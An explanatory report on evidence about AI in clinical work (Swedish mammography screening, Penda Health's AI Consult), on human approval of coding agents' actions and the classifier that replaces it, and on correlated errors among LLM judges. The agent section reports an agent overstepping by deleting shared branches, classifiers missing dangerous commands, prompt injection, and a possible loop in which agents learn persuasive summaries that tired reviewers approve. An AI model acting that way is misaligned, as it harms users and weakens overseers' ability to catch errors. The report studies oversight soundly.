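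The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues' figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so finding cancers that would never have caused harm would also raise sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds would help resolve this, because cancers caught early in one round should not appear in the next.

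MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre. In early 2026 it was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The European position paper cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, so the Swedish increase is less likely to have been peculiar to one centre.

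### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year supervised internship and treats everything from fevers in infants to heart disease. In 2024, Penda gave these clinicians an AI tool that reviewed a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its correct advice.

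Penda's second version, AI Consult, runs automatically. It sends the notes so far to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an entry, such as the patient's symptoms, a diagnosis or a prescription, and moves to another part of the record. The model replies with a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow adds a small bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her original decision. Unlike participants in the Oxford study, clinicians don't have to work out what to ask, but the model still receives only what they have typed.

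One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the details of implementation mattered. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Early versions also showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. When heavy use slowed the replies, its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

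From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

During the first month, clinicians had training but no active follow-up, and they left a serious concern unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. Penda began coaching them in March. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and clinicians saw how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved concern fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

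| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month | Reduction with AI, coaching period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. During the coaching period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI.

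Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the error rates are uncertain. This disagreement cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because the raters did not know which group a visit came from. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect better records of similar care. Better records are a less convincing explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions that the raters also found.

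The improvement came with longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice caused harm. One report described an infant with low oxygen who died after the software issued red alerts recommending oxygen and a second check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not reliably visible at that stage.

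OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of its employees are co-authors. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have influenced the results, but an independently funded and analyzed trial would be stronger evidence.

### Better decisions without clear benefits for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which began four days after the first study ended. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and randomly assigned the officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Penda was not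 fully independent of the trial, since some of its staff were among the authors and two held stock options in the company.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, but the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

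The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit. It was planned with enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that advises on common illnesses, many of which clear up without treatment. A later calculation suggested that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both diagnosis and treatment plan. This supports the first study's findings, but the reviewers again worked from the clinicians' records. Clinicians with the tool showed no clear improvement on more specific measures, including using antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure and detecting malnutrition in children, although some of these comparisons involved fewer than 400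 patients.

Clinicians may also have set aside too much good advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 82 alerts with doubtful advice and all 195 that clinicians followed fully, at least 439 would be cases where a clinician did not fully follow sound advice. In this setting, underreliance seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance.

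The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool, AI Consult, as safe. Fourteen patients with it and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and investigators attributed none of these events to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

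### Which features made the difference?

Both organisations gave the AI a specific job at a fixed point in existing work. The software ran automatically, and the clinician had usually formed a view before seeing its detailed advice. Both projects measured results that could have shown the AI was failing. The Swedish researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, with a minimum cancer detection rate, and Penda reviewed safety reports throughout. Penda relied heavily on training and coaching, while the Swedish trial relied on experienced specialists and detailed reading instructions.

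Hospitals that copy these features may not get the same results, because unsuccessful projects could share them too. AI Consult had nearly all of them in the later trial but did not clearly improve patients' health. The random assignment in each study gives good evidence about the whole package, but none randomly varied one feature while keeping the rest the same.

In MASAI, sending most mammograms to one radiologist reduced the number of readings, but removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal more cancers. The risk scores, the marks or the instruction to recall the highest-risk women must have helped radiologists find the extra cancers, unless they read more carefully when they knew nobody else would look. The trial cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show whether hiding the marks at first protected radiologists from automation bias, since no group saw them from the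 start. The result is consistent with the link that *AutoAnalysis* found between dividing the work and better performance, but does not show that the division caused the extra detection.

AI can probably also help in breast screening without MASAI's division of work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading.

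The evidence that coaching caused Penda's gains is weaker than the timing suggests. By March, clinicians had a month's experience with the tool, and Penda had made it faster and adjusted its alerts. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. Coaching probably persuaded clinicians to act on more alerts, since the share left unresolved fell sharply only among those with the tool. But the later trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, and reviewers still rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, though some of those clinicians may have been coached a few weeks earlier. To measure the effect of coaching, Penda would need to give everyone the tool and coach a randomly chosen half.

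The consequences of an AI error also differ. If AI Consult misses a wrong prescription, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool, unless the green tick reassures a clinician who would otherwise have checked again. If Transpara gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses the second radiologist who might have found it. The Swedish arrangement therefore needs stronger evidence of safety. That evidence is also easier to get in Sweden, because biopsies confirm the cancers that radiologists find and a cancer registry can reveal those they miss, whereas Penda rarely learns so clearly whether a diagnosis was right.

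A screening programme has to keep using that evidence as the software changes. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of them would have gone to two radiologists. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The upgrade could help radiologists agree on cancers they already find but do little about those they miss. A programme would have to track its own interval cancers to find out whether that happens.

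## Does human approval make AI agents' actions safe?

In Penda's clinics, software warned a clinician, who then decided what to do. An AI agent instead runs code or sends messages itself, and a person is responsible for stopping harmful actions, usually by answering permission prompts before the agent acts. The largest datasets on how people answer these prompts come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less.

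### How a coding agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. Claude Code can read files and search the code without asking her, because neither changes anything. Under its original default settings, it asks before writing to any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. She sees the proposed command, and the work stops until she approves or rejects it. A long task can produce dozens of these prompts, so she can't leave it running unattended.

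Developers can avoid approval prompts by writing an *allow rule*, which approves a type of command in advance, by clicking "don't ask again", or by turning the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for commands. Most of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so such a rule approves almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

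When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans. Many probably wanted a different design and saw no danger, so the 39% does not measure accidents avoided, but it does suggest that people will read and dispute a proposal that describes a whole piece of work.

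People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

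Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but as the company acknowledges, experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that people were paying attention, but not that they were preventing harm. People also interrupt after the agent has started work, when they can still undo a bad edit but may be too late to prevent the loss of a database.

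### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also measured directly whether people stop dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

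Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, its replacement for most permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model) reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. The table shows what happened to the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic published the totals and the counts of 800 and 6. The other two counts are calculated by subtraction.

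| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

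A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first one misses, and the testers did especially badly at this. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some dangerous commands may look harmless to both people and models.

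Whether such a small gain is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer spends five seconds on each prompt. If she caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, then without the classifier she would stop one for every 7,400 prompts, or about ten hours of reading. With the classifier, she would have to read about 175,000 prompts, or about 240 hours' worth, to stop one that it had missed. By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, adding her review to the classifier's would be justified only if a dangerous command did more harm, on average, than the loss of six weeks of her working time. Wiping a company's customer records could easily do that much harm, but deleting a scratch folder would not.

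The testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Developers call this *approval fatigue*. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click quickly see more prompts in the same time and may have been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts might prevent fatigue but would not be enough to make them reliable.

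### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic paid for the experiment, published it and sells the product that performed better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely dealt with it. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack.

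The testers had nothing to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could erase her own project, but people who know they are being evaluated also usually take more care. Real stakes are unlikely to reverse the result, because they would have to raise the testers' rate more than sixfold to match the classifier's. They could, however, make the human contribution larger than 0.6 points.

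The planted commands are a more serious limitation, because they may have had little to do with the work in progress. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised, so it should block an unrelated command relatively easily. But dangerous commands in real work are often overeager attempts to do what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

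In a test on 52 real actions of this kind, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So some people do stop dangerous commands in real work, and they may have stopped some that the classifier missed. But the test cannot show how often people fail to notice dangerous actions, because it included only actions that somebody noticed.

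Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the safety systems may have flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

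On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. It had conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already examines every action carefully. The experiment is compatible with the advice to review high-stakes changes, because it measured how people answer a stream of routine prompts. It did not measure how they examine one change they know to be critical, so it provides no evidence that they do this well.

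### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor oversight is due more to how agents are designed than to the people who approve their actions. They say an agent's user has to get the task done while also inspecting the agent's plans, commands and messages between components, which the agent can produce faster than anyone can read. Because most steps are fine, they argue, the user starts to watch passively and over time loses the skill and knowledge needed to step in.

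Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way this could get worse. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains its agent on that signal, the agent could learn to write more of the confident, easy-to-skim summaries that tired users approve, and users would then check even less. In experiments, Wen and colleagues found that training on hurried people's approval can make a model's errors more convincing. Nobody has yet shown the whole feedback loop in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one.

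Interviews with developers support part of this account. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Besides answering prompts, these developers restricted the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. If so, the 39% rejection rate for plans is less reassuring, because a developer can examine a plan carefully and then fail to notice when the agent departs from it.

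The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within one session, so it may reflect tiredness that a break would relieve. Studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy had conflicting results on whether their skill suffers. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones, whereas one might expect the opposite if overseeing agents steadily dulled people's attention. This comparison is not decisive, because people who find the agent hard to supervise may stop using it before their 750th session.

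One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions while trying to follow a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend many ways to improve human review. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes for review together. A reviewer could record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff and assign approval to people who don't benefit from granting it quickly. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work to measure how reliably their own reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 participants. However, Mitchell and colleagues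 warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

Their paper does not test these remedies. It has more in common with Anthropic's position than its title suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both want to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. They disagree mainly about how to make up for weak human review. Anthropic hands most of the reviewing to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to keep people capable of doing it. The first approach raises Bainbridge's old problem, since a person who sees a prompt once a week may read it attentively or may no longer know enough about the work to judge it. The second depends on companies accepting slower agents.

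### What the law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Ordinary coding is not among these uses, but an agent that screened job applicants could be covered. The text of the provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that supply such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must reach its users in a form that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

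- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

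These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

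Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every action. People could therefore oversee a system by watching it and interrupting it, as Anthropic observed experienced users doing. In its February study, Anthropic argued against laws that would require approval of each action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would profit if there were no such laws, but its later experiment supports the argument.

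It is harder to establish whether oversight works. A company could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and the reviewers could still approve six out of seven dangerous actions. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognises automation bias, and that testing compliance is likely to be complex.

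Knowing about the bias may not help much. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column that ran in The Straits Times, notes that many people trust machines even after being warned not to. In a Volvo experiment it describes, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. The column suggests that pilots have done better because airlines train them in how each mode of automation works and fails. Such training gives people specific errors to look for, unlike a general warning.

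### When a human in the loop makes things worse

Weak oversight can do harm even when the reviewer catches some errors, such as one in seven. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* explains how. Many of the 41 policies it surveys let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person is involved. Washington State, for example, allows its agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if they are subject to "meaningful human review". If the reviewer cannot do what the policy assumes, the condition adds little protection but still makes the algorithm acceptable. Officials then adopt a faulty algorithm they might otherwise have rejected, and when it fails, they and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

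Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not conclude that governments should drop human oversight and let algorithms decide.

Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is too broad to fit some later evidence. In the knee study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors. They had an image to examine and had already made a diagnosis, whereas a tester at her fiftieth prompt had neither. But this variation strengthens the case for Green's main proposal, because an agency must collect the evidence he asks for to find out whether its own overseers can catch errors reliably.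 The AI Act also answers part of his objection, because suppliers must still meet its other requirements and oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to Green's worry about blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers.

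Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

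A permission prompt could put a developer in a similar position. If she approves a destructive command at the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, the record will show that a person authorised it, but not that the same design leads most people to approve. She bears more responsibility if she turned the prompts off herself, because she had the time and knowledge to make that choice. The company that built the agent also had a choice, and it had data on how rarely people refuse.

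### The best case for a human veto

A user may know what she wanted, which no classifier can work out. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic could not fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions without losing more than it gained. The user could settle the matter at once if the agent asked, "This will permanently erase your colleagues' earlier versions. Do you want that?" She could answer without needing to decode a command or judge the agent's competence.

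An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions might rarely need to ask. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. The estimate relies on an AI model's reading of each action in isolation. It also covers many kinds of agent, so the rate for a coding agent could be quite different. The agent would also fail to ask whenever it did not recognise that an action was irreversible.

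A human veto can also protect against mistakes that an agent may share with the model checking it. The experiment gives only slight support for this, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. However, the testers were reading commands on a project that was not theirs, so they could not have objected that they never wanted the result. A fairer test would plant unwanted but plausible actions in people's own projects and ask them about the consequences in plain words.

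Finally, people may be entitled to refuse an action on their own computer, or a decision about their own lives, however accurate the system is. This argument does not depend on how many bad actions people catch, but it supports only a right to refuse, which is less than approval prompts are usually said to provide. That right does not make the user an effective safety check or give a company grounds to blame her for every action she failed to stop.

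## Can one AI system check another?

When people approve almost everything, as they do with a coding agent's permission prompts, a developer can have a second AI model do the checking. Developers also use models to grade benchmark answers, filter training data by keeping only examples that several models approve, and review drafts before a person sees them. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. Even a highly accurate judge isn't useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, because it will approve the outputs that most need correcting.

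### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability *m*². Otherwise, let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. Then

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ·*m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% of errors get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second checker misses 55% of the errors that got past the first. A company that tested the checkers separately and multiplied their miss rates would here underestimate the share of errors that get past both by a factor of more than five.

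Adding more checkers does little to solve the problem of correlated errors. If *n* checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number stays below 1/ρ no matter how many checkers there are, so at ρ = 0.5 a hundred checkers provide less information than two independent ones.

### How often models fail together

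Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response is right. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With an 8% error rate, that correlation implies that two models are both wrong in 4.8% of cases, about seven times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. The measured rate was 7.7 times the rate expected under independence. The three models together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

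Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Across six leading models, judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

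Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen their wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the company. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions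 that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar trend in 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the paper compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this continues, model errors will become more alike just as people find them harder to spot.

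AI judges with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. For each decision model, they took 84 errors it had made with especially high confidence and looked at the verdicts of three LLM judges on the same cases. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on the judges' record on similar cases. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

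These shared errors limit *cascades*, a common arrangement in which a cheap judge handles every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to an LLM. No cascade that used one of the cheaper LLM judges as the fallback beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the right answers to decide which cases to pass on. Cascades did save money, often more than half the cost of the best LLM judge.

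The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is not a suitable value of ρ for the two-checker formula. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an event that nobody could have foreseen appears as a shared error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. People on the forecasting site that supplied the questions did much better than the models, so bad luck probably does not explain all of the shared error.

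### Bias towards similar models

An AI judge without an answer key tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Developers often try to avoid this by not letting a model grade its own work, but the bias extends to other models that resemble the judge.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the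 multiple-choice questions right and Llama got 51%.

A judge might give these higher scores because it responds to a familiar style, but shared mistakes alone could produce them. Kim and colleagues ruled out style by using each judge's own answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key. The judges still overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. A developer who grades a new model with an older one may therefore miss some of the improvement.

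*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter test on questions about medical images. The researchers looked only at wrong answers and hid which model had produced each one. They also adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

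Two judges can fail on the same question because they learned the same falsehood or because the question is hard for anyone. They can also appear to fail when both are right and the answer key is wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, but notes that differences in difficulty could produce such clusters.

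Two judges may both miss a tumour because it is hard to see or because they had similar training. The danger to the patient is the same either way. But if the tumour is hard to see, using a second company's model may not help, because that model may miss it too. If both judges are marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong, they have not missed anything.

Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in several ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 15 models making numerical estimates, includes one of the few direct audits of an answer key.

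| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | counted only questions that both models got wrong | accuracy alone cannot inflate agreement, but they did not adjust for difficulty |
| Goel and colleagues | compared easier and harder questions | similarity was only slightly higher on harder ones |
| Spiro | removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training | correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78, but this does not test for difficulty |
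| Kohli | grouped items by how much people disagreed about them | difficulty explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and up to about a third on others with finer groups |
| Hossain and colleagues | adjusted for how hard weaker models found each pair | correlation among leading judges stayed at 0.47 on RewardBench |
| Hossain and colleagues | reversed 1% to 10% of labels at random, for weaker judges only | correlation rose from 0.21 to at most 0.23 |
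| Rao and Callison-Burch | separated cases on which human raters agreed from those on which they did not | raters had disagreed on 62 of 72 of Jev's confident errors |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | removed the 5.5% of items with suspect answers | the models' shared error changed by 5.3% |

These checks make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the correlation, but they are less convincing in ruling out wrong keys, particularly for the most accurate judges. Suppose two judges each disagree with the key on 8% of pairs, and the key is wrong on 4% of all pairs. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. For judges that disagree with the key on 37% of pairs, as the weaker ones did, the same mislabelling would add only about 0.01. Reversing labels therefore had little effect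 on the weaker judges, but that does not show how much of the 0.56 correlation among leading judges is real. Finding out would require rechecking the pairs on which those judges jointly disagree with the key.

Wrong answer keys could also exaggerate the trend towards more similar errors in better models. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

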